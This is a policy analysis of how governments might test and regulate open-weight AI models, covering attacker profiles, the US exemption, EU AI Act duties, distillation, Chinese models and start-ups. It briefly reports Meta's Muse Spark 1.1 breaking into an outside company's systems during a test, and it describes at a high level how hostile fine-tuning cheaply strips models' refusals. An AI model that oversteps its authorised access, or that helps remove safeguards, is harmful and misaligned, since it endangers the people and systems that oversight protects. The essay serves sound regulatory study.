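Worst-case tests can also miss methods that attackers invent later. The developer of a closed model can respond to a new method by changing the service, but attackers can keep trying new methods on the same published weights for years. A rule could allow for this by setting a margin below the threshold, though a large margin would catch many models that never become dangerous.

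Testers also need to know which attacker to imitate, because a student with one graphics card would get very different results from an intelligence agency. Zhang proposes describing the attacker before the tests begin, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A rule might require testers to imitate five experienced engineers with $1 million and six months. Every publisher would then face the same test, and officials could not specify a stronger attacker for a company they disliked.

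Small publishers have an extra reason to leave this work to a government team or shared evaluator, because they may have nowhere secure to store a model they have deliberately made dangerous. They would have to hand over their weights, but they have less to lose than a closed laboratory because they plan to publish them soon anyway.

### The same standard applied to different facts

Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should cross a risk threshold at a lower level of capability than closed models, when both are tested as released. In their account, a model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from where people will use it, who might misuse it, and what abilities someone could get out of it exceeds the harm society can withstand. Publication increases all three sources of risk because the model can run anywhere, many more people can alter it, and testers have to count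 abilities that fine-tuning might add.

Publication may also help with the fourth, since defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems. The authors accept that this could justify a higher threshold over time. They recommend an overall judgement and give no formula, so two officials following their approach could reach different answers about the same model.

An open-weight publisher could fairly ask why its model should face a lower limit than a rival's, and the answer depends on what officials measure. For example, a hypothetical rule might require a review of any model that scores 50 or more on a cyber test.

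| Test condition | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---:|---:|
| As released, with safeguards | 20 | 30 |
| With safeguards removed | 60 | 45 |
| After hostile fine-tuning | 65 | 55 |

Under a threshold of 50, neither the closed model nor the open one needs a review if officials test them as released. If officials only remove the safeguards, they review the closed model but miss the open one. If they test both after hostile fine-tuning, both need a review. The open model is then reviewed even though it scores only 30 as released, as Tse and colleagues recommend, without officials setting a special limit for it.

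After the review, officials might let the closed model go ahead and ask the open publisher to wait, even though the closed model is more capable. The public would get a closed model that scores 20 as long as its safeguards hold, but could turn the open model into one that scores 55. This would not be selective treatment, because officials can state and test the difference in what attackers could use.

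The comparison is unfair if officials assume the worst about open models and the best about closed ones, which have weaknesses too. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, notes that people on the chat service Discord got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos when only a small group was supposed to have it. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune their models, which can override safeguards. Officials should therefore test how easily attackers could bypass a closed model's protections or steal its weights, and count any weaknesses they find against it.

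MacCarthy argues that removable safeguards do not justify treating open models differently, because people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. This is a good argument for reviewing both kinds of model, but it is less convincing as a claim that the risks are equal, since the developer of a closed model can stop offering fine-tuning or close a user's account.

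### The American exemption and the plan to end it

Open-weight developers began asking for an exemption soon after Trump signed the June order. According to a press account that Lambert quotes, a representative of the American company Reflection AI argued at a 9 June meeting that open models should have exemptions based on their capabilities. Reflection had not yet released a public model and had an interest in the outcome.

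Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, predicted on 12 July that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. There were some grounds for this fear, as Semafor reported in July that a senior White House official had left open further action on open-source models, particularly over concerns about China.

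On 4 August, however, officials told companies that the new framework would not cover open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed this. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. This wording leaves officials free to ask for tests before release.

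The exemption may have been temporary from the start. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) cites sources who said that officials at the same briefing described adding open models later as something they were considering. Nine days after the briefing, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached "frontier-level capabilities".

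The government was still withholding the framework at the end of October, so it is unclear whether officials made the change. An open-weight publisher planning a December 2026 launch therefore can't tell from any public document whether the government expects to test its model first.

Even if officials extended the framework, its effect would depend on what "frontier-level" means. If the threshold is Fable 5's level in June, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo would need a review. If it is the level of today's best models, Ergo would not need one, and almost no other open-weight model would either, as long as open-weight models trail the best ones.

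Reports differ on why officials chose the exemption. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing, according to the Daily Signal. The timing fits MacCarthy's account but doesn't prove it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests another motive, that the administration may want more American open models after Chinese ones drew attention.

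### How an exemption can help or hurt open publishers

An exempt publisher avoids the cost of a review and may win customers while a closed rival waits. But some of those customers may prefer a model the government has tested, as open-weight developers fear. PYMNTS notes that banks and payment companies like open-weight models because they can control their costs and keep data on their own systems, but they also have to manage the risk that someone has removed the safeguards. A government test could reassure them. An exempt publisher can't get one, even if it is willing to wait, unless officials let open publishers volunteer.

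Exemption from review also doesn't protect a publisher from other government action, such as the export controls that officials used against Fable 5. If an untested open model contributed to a serious attack, officials might respond with broad restrictions on open models. Good test results from before release would help a publisher, and other publishers that had done nothing wrong, defend themselves.

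The exemption can also make safety testing depend on a business decision. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which broke into an outside company's systems during a test, is a closed model. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that Meta's wish to give the newer model away is no reason to excuse it from tests. This is the best argument against the exemption, because publication makes any remaining fault harder to correct.

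Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost". Under the exemption, American developers of closed models would face a review that some foreign competitors avoid, although ending it would not by itself make those competitors submit their models.

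### The European rule for open models

The EU AI Act also exempts open-source general-purpose models from some requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of exempt models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or instructions for companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Its licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that bars commercial use or sets limits based on the number of users doesn't qualify. Kimi K3's licence might not qualify because it requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

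Under the EU AI Act, the developer of an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act has no general waiting period and doesn't require the Commission's approval before release. Because the developer does most of the checking itself, a European publisher is less likely to have a finished model it can't release than an American publisher would be under a strict review rule.

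The duties are formally the same for open and closed models, but they are harder to carry out once the weights are published. An open publisher can report only the incidents it hears about, and it can't add a filter to other people's copies. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would remove it only from official download pages, not from private computers. According to a recital in the Act, early notice is especially important for developers who plan an open-source release, because enforcing the rules may be harder afterwards.

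### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3's release in July led some American officials to consider restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July, companies defended open release in a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign, published a reply three days after the letter.

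The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and established businesses build on advanced models without training their own. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition lowers prices. Amodei agrees with much of this and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Both sides also accept that developers lose control of published weights, a risk the signatories call "real and distinct". They disagree mainly about what follows. The signatories think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They expect many independent researchers to find and fix more problems than a few closed companies could, as happened with open-source software. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

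Amodei thinks the opposite result is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and delivering a defence would take years. The comparison with software is weaker here because vaccinating a population takes much longer than fixing a software flaw, which a programmer can do in a day. Even for software, an improved version of an open model protects only those who install it, and an attacker can keep using the old one.

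The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until someone has used a model to cause harm, it is a poor rule for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. But the signatories also support rigorous evaluation and don't directly reject tests before release. Some of them might accept a review that measured only dangerous abilities.

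Amodei expects the mandatory tests he proposes to settle whether open models pose more risk. Tests can show what a model can do and how easily attackers can remove its safeguards. They can't fully settle whether release helps defenders more than attackers, because that also depends on how quickly hospitals install updates or governments prepare for an outbreak. Officials would also need evidence about those things.

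Neither side argues for banning open-weight models. Amodei says a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals and would protect American AI companies from competition. Both sides want targeted measures against improper distillation. The signatories stress that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, while Amodei emphasizes its use by Chinese companies.

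The commercial interests are large on both sides. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Hugging Face hosts the models, Meta and Mistral publish them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. Free models increase demand for all these companies' other products. Google and OpenAI mainly sell closed models but have also published open ones. They signed only after initially abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

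Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite interest, and David Sacks and others accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Lambert makes the same accusation about Anthropic's campaign against distillation, although his newsletter is among the signatories. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would have protected his company but says that was never his goal. Under his proposal, a failed test would probably hurt an open publisher more than Anthropic, which could add safeguards and release its model anyway.

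### When withholding a model delays defenders more

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a mathematical way to examine the disagreement about attackers and defenders. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal another model or build its own, while a volunteer who maintains important software may have to wait for a public release.

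Suppose a group would find an adequate substitute for the model at a constant average rate of *λ* per year. Its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model would give the group an ability worth *q*, releasing it adds *q* × e^(−*λt*) to what the group could expect to have by then without the release. A group that can find a substitute faster therefore gains less from the release.

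The first row below uses Commey's illustrative rates and assumes that the model is worth 1 to each group. The other rows are Commey's counterexamples. The last two columns show how much immediate release adds to each group's expected ability one year later.

| Situation | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers find substitutes somewhat faster | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
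| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

With the first set of rates, withholding the model hinders defenders more than attackers. This supports the signatories' argument, but only for sophisticated attackers who have other options. A teenager or small-time criminal may be unable to get a similar model elsewhere, and release then gives that person almost the full benefit. Such people, whom Commey calls opportunistic attackers, can make release harmful even when it barely helps a foreign government.

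Commey then compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards. The comparison includes the benefits of open access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for losing the ability to recall the model. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and immediate publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%.

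These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases when Commey allowed a wider range and in 7.7% with a narrower one. The results are more useful for showing which conditions favor permanent control. It was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was low and in 38.2% when it was high. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

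The model has no measured rates for real attackers or defenders. It also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, although one foreign release could supply both on the same day. Officials therefore can't use it to decide whether a particular AI model should be published, but they can use it to identify what they should estimate: how soon each group could get a substitute, how useful the AI model would be to each group, and how many new attackers a free download would enable.

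### Options between release and refusal

Tse and colleagues sort models into three groups after testing. Developers can release a green model in full, but must hold a red one until it is reassessed. For yellow models, whose risks are tolerable only with further measures, they suggest staged release, access for approved researchers or a hosted service while the developer considers publication. These options give officials more choice, but nearly all of them must be used before anyone outside the developer gets an unrestricted copy.

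In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a service and publishes the weights later. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. During the early stages, the developer can watch for misuse, stop the release if it finds a serious problem, and earn money from the service. A small publisher without its own hosting business would have to find a hosting partner or do without the income.

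Approved researchers can also download the weights before everyone else. This lets them examine the model's internal workings, which a hosted service usually doesn't allow. However, a single leaked copy would make the weights public, so this option suits models for which a leak would be bad but not catastrophic.

Early access for defenders helps only if they finish strengthening their systems before the weights are published and before attackers get a similar model. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, Commey's formula for the chance that defenders finish in time, given a window of *τ* years before publication, is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)). Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 per year for defenders, who would then take nearly five months on average, and 0.95 per year for attackers. These rates give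 the following results for different windows.

| Head start for defenders | Chance that they finish in time |
|---|---:|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| Six months | 60% |
| One year | 70% |

On these assumptions, a 30-day window would usually be too short, but a longer one would help little if defenders were slow. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time and an unlimited one 11.1%. Officials should therefore choose defenders who can install protection quickly, and should measure their progress.

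Developers can also remove hazardous material, such as detailed information about dangerous viruses, from the training data. Studies that Tse and colleagues review found that models trained on filtered data resist hostile fine-tuning much better than models that developers try to make safe after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. Other methods try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but attackers have reversed their effects by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

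Filtering training data has limits, because a user can give the model the missing information through a web search or a document, and researchers don't yet know exactly which data produces which ability. Filtering will probably work better for specialised biology than for hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is also useful to an ordinary programmer. It also has to happen before training, so if officials first see a model 30 days before release, their advice about the data comes months too late. They need to publish that advice in advance or talk to developers before training starts.

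Ordinary safeguards are worth including even though experts can remove them, because they still stop many other people. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' use of the model by 13%, though these figures are invented. Officials should credit such safeguards for reducing casual misuse but assume that a capable attacker will get past them.

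If none of these measures is enough, officials can ask the publisher to delay releasing the weights. Lambert's concern about indefinite delay is reasonable, because officials may face more criticism for approving a dangerous model than for holding back a useful one. A rule could end the delay on a set date unless officials publish new evidence for extending it. Officials should also reconsider the delay as soon as a similar open model appears elsewhere, because from then on it mainly hurts the publisher and the people waiting to use its model.

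## Fine-tuned, distilled and foreign models

A review rule needs a developer whom officials can order to submit a model. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after the launch, when an independent developer identified the base. If such a model crossed a capability threshold, officials would have to choose whether to demand the submission from Anysphere, which sells it, or from Moonshot, which is in China and can ignore them.

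### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such changes are hard to measure, the Commission offers the rough test mentioned earlier of whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

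The European Commission chose a share of compute over a fixed amount because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications are big enough to count today. A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the new version. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

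The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "substantial modification" in two senses. In its definition of a frontier model, the phrase covers further training, which adds to the compute total. Elsewhere, the U.S. House of Representatives text defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature. This is somewhat circular, because a developer must judge the risk to know whether it has to assess it. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Until then, a small fine-tuner could not be sure whether it inherits the original model's compute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the penalty for breaking the reporting rules at up to $1 million per violation per day.

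Under a test based on added capability, whoever modified a model would become responsible if the modified version crossed the review threshold and the original did not. The amount of compute used would not matter.

### A $9,000 modification

Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. If we assume that Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the original training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula given earlier (6 × *N* × *D*), and the European limit for a modifier would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

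Two hypothetical companies then adapt the model. One trains it on 10 billion tokens of exploit-writing exercises, and the other on 13 trillion tokens of text in languages the original handles badly. The review threshold is 50 points on a cyber test.

| | Exploit-writing version | Language version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Added compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the original compute | 0.03% | 43% |
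| Computing cost at the chip price used earlier | $9,000 | $11 million |
| Cyber score before and after | 42, then 58 | 42, then 42 |
| New provider under the EU compute test? | No | Yes |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP in total? | No | No |
| Above the capability threshold? | Yes | No |

The harmless modification meets the EU test, while the dangerous one falls short of the threshold by a factor of a thousand. The Commission could argue that the exploit-writing version meets the principle behind the test because its capabilities changed significantly, but the company could make a strong reply by citing the Commission's own FAQ.

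Real modifications can be this cheap. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report discussed below estimated that cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400. At the same chip price, $4,400 buys about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The modification makes the model's existing abilities available to anyone who asks, which matters as much to a victim of misuse as a new ability would.

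A capability test for modifiers would be hard to apply because there are so many modified models. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that the site Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. A quick test that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would flag more than 1,100 of them. Testing a model could also cost more than modifying it.

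Officials can avoid most of this work by testing the original model after hostile fine-tuning. In the example, such a test would probably have shown that Kimi K3 could reach about 58, so the exploit-writing company would have revealed nothing new. Modifiers would then need their own test only if nobody had tested the original that way, or if they trained on hacking or dangerous biology and scored above the result on record. This rule would leave ordinary businesses alone, but it would depend on modifiers reporting their training data honestly.

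It can also be unclear who the modifier is. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe a service from their company, Applied Compute, that lets customers fine-tune all of Kimi K3. The customer chooses the data, and Applied Compute runs the training. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which is a reasonable starting point because whoever controls them can also withhold the finished model.

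### How distillation makes capability cheap

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Answers that show the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

A small firm can start with free open weights and train them on a stronger model's answers. Collecting 10 billion tokens of answers at $15 per million, the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, would cost $150,000. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on those answers would add about $9,000. Salaries and failed attempts would add more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of developing the stronger model.

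Adding the stronger model's compute to the small firm's total would not fix a compute rule. If the stronger model uses 500 billion parameters per token, writing 10 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold. The small firm benefits from research, data and training that another company paid for, none of which counts toward its total. A capability test measures the finished model, so officials don't need to prove where its abilities came from. Testers should use unfamiliar tasks, though, because a distilled model may have learned good answers to common test questions without being able to solve new problems.

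### What is known about large-scale distillation

In a 2025 report, the House China Select Committee said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science office warned of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, mainly from China, that used proxy accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed allegations in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the agencies, Moonshot used "significant"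 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The claim about Z.ai fits Graphistry's earlier suspicion about GLM-5.2.

The agencies can see intelligence and company records that outsiders can't, so their account deserves more weight than a rival's complaint, though some details need care. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under a permissive licence, so not every entry is evidence of wrongdoing. The agencies also call distillation legitimate when companies use it properly.

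The dates also limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 had been public for less than three weeks in total. That was enough time to improve the last stages of training but hardly enough to shape the whole model.

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* instead says changes to the model's structure, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Both accounts could be partly right. Anthropic says distillation cannot let Chinese developers match the best American models, which would mean much of the remaining work is their own.

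Companies struggle to stop the practice. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but it can often identify them only after much of the distillation is done, according to PPC Land (2026). A review rule should apply even while that dispute continues. A distilled model that can break into a hospital's computer systems needs a review, whether its developer paid for the training data, stole it or wrote it.

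### Kimi K3 and the reach of a domestic rule

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. By the end of that day, seven companies were selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An American review that began that morning could not have recalled the published weights.

The June order could not have made Moonshot wait, because it is voluntary even for American companies. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might include Moonshot. But Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the bill's compute threshold. Even then, the government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States.

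The EU's AI Act applies to a provider in any country that places a model on the EU market, and the Commission counts uploading a model for download there as placing it on the market. Training on about 16 trillion tokens would have been enough to put Moonshot's model over the EU threshold. Moonshot would then owe the same safety duties as a European developer and would need a representative in the EU. If Moonshot refused, the Commission could restrict the model's sale but could not recall existing copies.

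Review could put American open-weight publishers at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. If an American model matches Kimi K3 on every dangerous ability, holding it for a 30-day review doesn't hinder attackers, because they can already download Kimi K3. But the publisher loses a month of customers, some of whom will build on the Chinese model and may not switch back.

That is a good reason to make the review short when equally dangerous weights are already available, but officials still need to test the American model to know how it compares with Kimi K3.

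The complete solution would be for China to test its own models to the same standard. Amodei thinks limited co-operation on biological weapons may be possible because China has the same interest in preventing them. For now, a domestic rule has to work without China's co-operation.

### Rules on buying, using and hosting Chinese models

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

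The report used three companies as examples. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere had built Composer 2. According to Bot Mutiny's account, the report said that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. It also said that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the past year.

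The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, which is much quicker than rebuilding a phone network. The chairs' argument that models are harder to trace than equipment is more convincing, and Composer 2 is an example.

Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also include a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In July, Senator Tom Cotton had asked for a similar ban covering agencies and contractors.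 He argued that developers may hide backdoors in the weights and that audits give only limited assurance, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

Officials have considered tougher measures. According to an Axios report cited by PPC Land, the White House weighed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. Officials who worried about harming innovation stopped both plans.

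| Rule | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on government purchasing | Keep models with possible hidden flaws out of federal work | Affect criminals or most private companies |
| Ban on commercial use | Stop law-abiding American firms from relying on the models | Stop attackers, who can download the weights |
| Entity List | Make it harder for a laboratory to buy American technology | Recall or block published weights |
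| Duties on hosting companies | Add monitoring and filters to the easiest way of using a large model | Reach private copies or foreign hosts |

Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3, but the trade listing did not stop anyone from downloading the model. The House report also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. No American rule on purchasing or business use would have prevented these breaches.

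Purchasing rules address a different danger. Bot Mutiny says the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A hacking test would not reveal that flaw, and a capability threshold would never apply to most of these models, so government buyers have a legitimate reason to consider a model's origin. But if officials used origin instead of a capability threshold, they would restrict a harmless Chinese program that summarises phone calls and overlook an American open-weight model that could attack a power station.

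There are milder options. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An August commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, though it also calls for direct action to weaken China's AI developers.

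### Who is left with duties

When nobody can reach the developer, the government can still test an open-weight model, because it can download the weights without permission. In a June report, CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of an advanced Chinese system. Three days is too short to test hacking ability thoroughly, but a first estimate would help software makers know what to prepare for. An official test would also save hundreds of companies from each paying for the same test.

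Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can give early warning of a release. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) showed a public countdown to that model's release. A rule could require such sites to tell officials about planned releases of very large models and to label or remove models that fail a test. Removal would have a modest effect, since a developer can publish the files elsewhere. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company that uploads a model is its provider and the site is not. This is fair because the site's operator neither trained the model nor knows what it can do.

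Companies that run models for paying customers can do much more. They can watch for attacks, block requests and close accounts, which restores some of the control that the developer gave up. Their role is greatest for huge models, because most people will pay a host rather than arrange the hardware themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A determined criminal could rent those chips for about $40 an hour at the earlier price and run the model privately, so the rule would need to cover large rentals of computing power as well as hosting services.

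Kimi K3's licence happens to make the larger hosts easier to find. It requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Smaller hosts need no agreement, so officials would have to look for them on marketplaces such as OpenRouter.

Business users should have the lightest duties. Airbnb, for example, should know which model its customer-service assistant runs on and limit what the assistant can do inside its systems, but it has no reason to test whether the assistant can attack a browser. States could impose these duties even if the FRONTIER Act passed, because the bill preserves their power to regulate how companies deploy and use AI.

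European law can put a much heavier burden on a downstream company. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. The Commission wants every model to have a responsible company. But if the model poses systemic risk, a ten-person start-up could have safety duties for a model it did not train and can't fully examine.

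### Objections from start-ups

Start-ups that build on open weights can cite the economic case in the open letter of July 2026, especially that they avoid paying a leading laboratory's prices for every task. DoorDash signed the letter, as did many companies that sell services to start-ups, so the signatories have a direct interest. Even the House investigators accept part of the argument. The House China Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) says that American companies should not have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and Chinese open weights.

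At the time of the House report, few American models were close substitutes for Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo has since narrowed that gap, but a start-up that had already adapted a Chinese model would still have to redo its fine-tuning and tests. A replacement that takes six months could put a company with six months of cash out of business, while DoorDash could treat it as an expense.

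Barring federal contractors from using Chinese models could also affect companies that don't sell to the government. A contractor may tell all its software suppliers to remove these models, because a blanket ban is easier than checking each product. Start-ups would then lose customers for using models well below any capability threshold. The waiver in the House proposal would help more if suppliers could apply for it directly and low-risk uses qualified automatically.

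Liability for hosts would raise similar problems. A large cloud company could insure itself against a breach, while a small host would probably drop Chinese models or charge much more for them. Measures against distillation can hurt start-ups too. The agencies advise American laboratories to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A fast-growing start-up can show the same pattern of use, and if a laboratory altered the answers it received, it might never learn why its product had become less reliable.

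Supporters of restrictions reply that companies won't protect themselves. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, told The Record that firms would "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". This is a fair argument for requiring disclosure and basic security, which cost a small company little, but it does not show that a start-up should be held responsible for a base model's hacking ability.

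A start-up should therefore be exempt from capability review if it names its base model, officials have already tested that model after hostile fine-tuning, and its own training has nothing to do with hacking or dangerous biology. It would lose the exemption if it sold a version trained to write exploits, even if the training cost only $9,000.

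## Keeping one rule from being applied selectively

Under a common threshold, officials no longer decide whether a model with a given score qualifies for review. They still decide which models to test, how long a review lasts, what the developer must change, who gets early access and whether to use some other power instead. An official who wants to help or hurt a company can do so through any of these decisions without changing the threshold. A common threshold therefore prevents selective treatment only if the review procedure limits these decisions too. Most of the available limits take time or reduce secrecy, and some burden small developers more than large ones.

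### Which models officials test

The reported August definition covers "state of the art" models without explaining the phrase. Dean Ball argued in a June post for the Foundation for American Innovation that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do before releasing a model as capable as Mythos. If nobody knows the standard, a company can't show that officials relaxed it for another company, so the obvious safeguard is to publish the criteria.

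Published criteria are slow to change. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support government approval of dangerous models but warn about the ordinary American procedure for major regulations. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. A new threshold could therefore take eight months, not counting the time to write it. At the recent pace, the best models would gain about 9 points on the Epoch index in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from parts of this procedure. Another option is to put the method in a regulation and let officials change the number by issuing a public notice that gives their reasons.

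Even with a precise threshold, officials could apply the rule selectively by testing every update from one company and none from its rival. The hybrid rule described earlier removes most of this discretion because every model above a set amount of compute gets the same first test. Officials would still need the power to test a suspicious model below that amount, and they should record their reasons when they use it.

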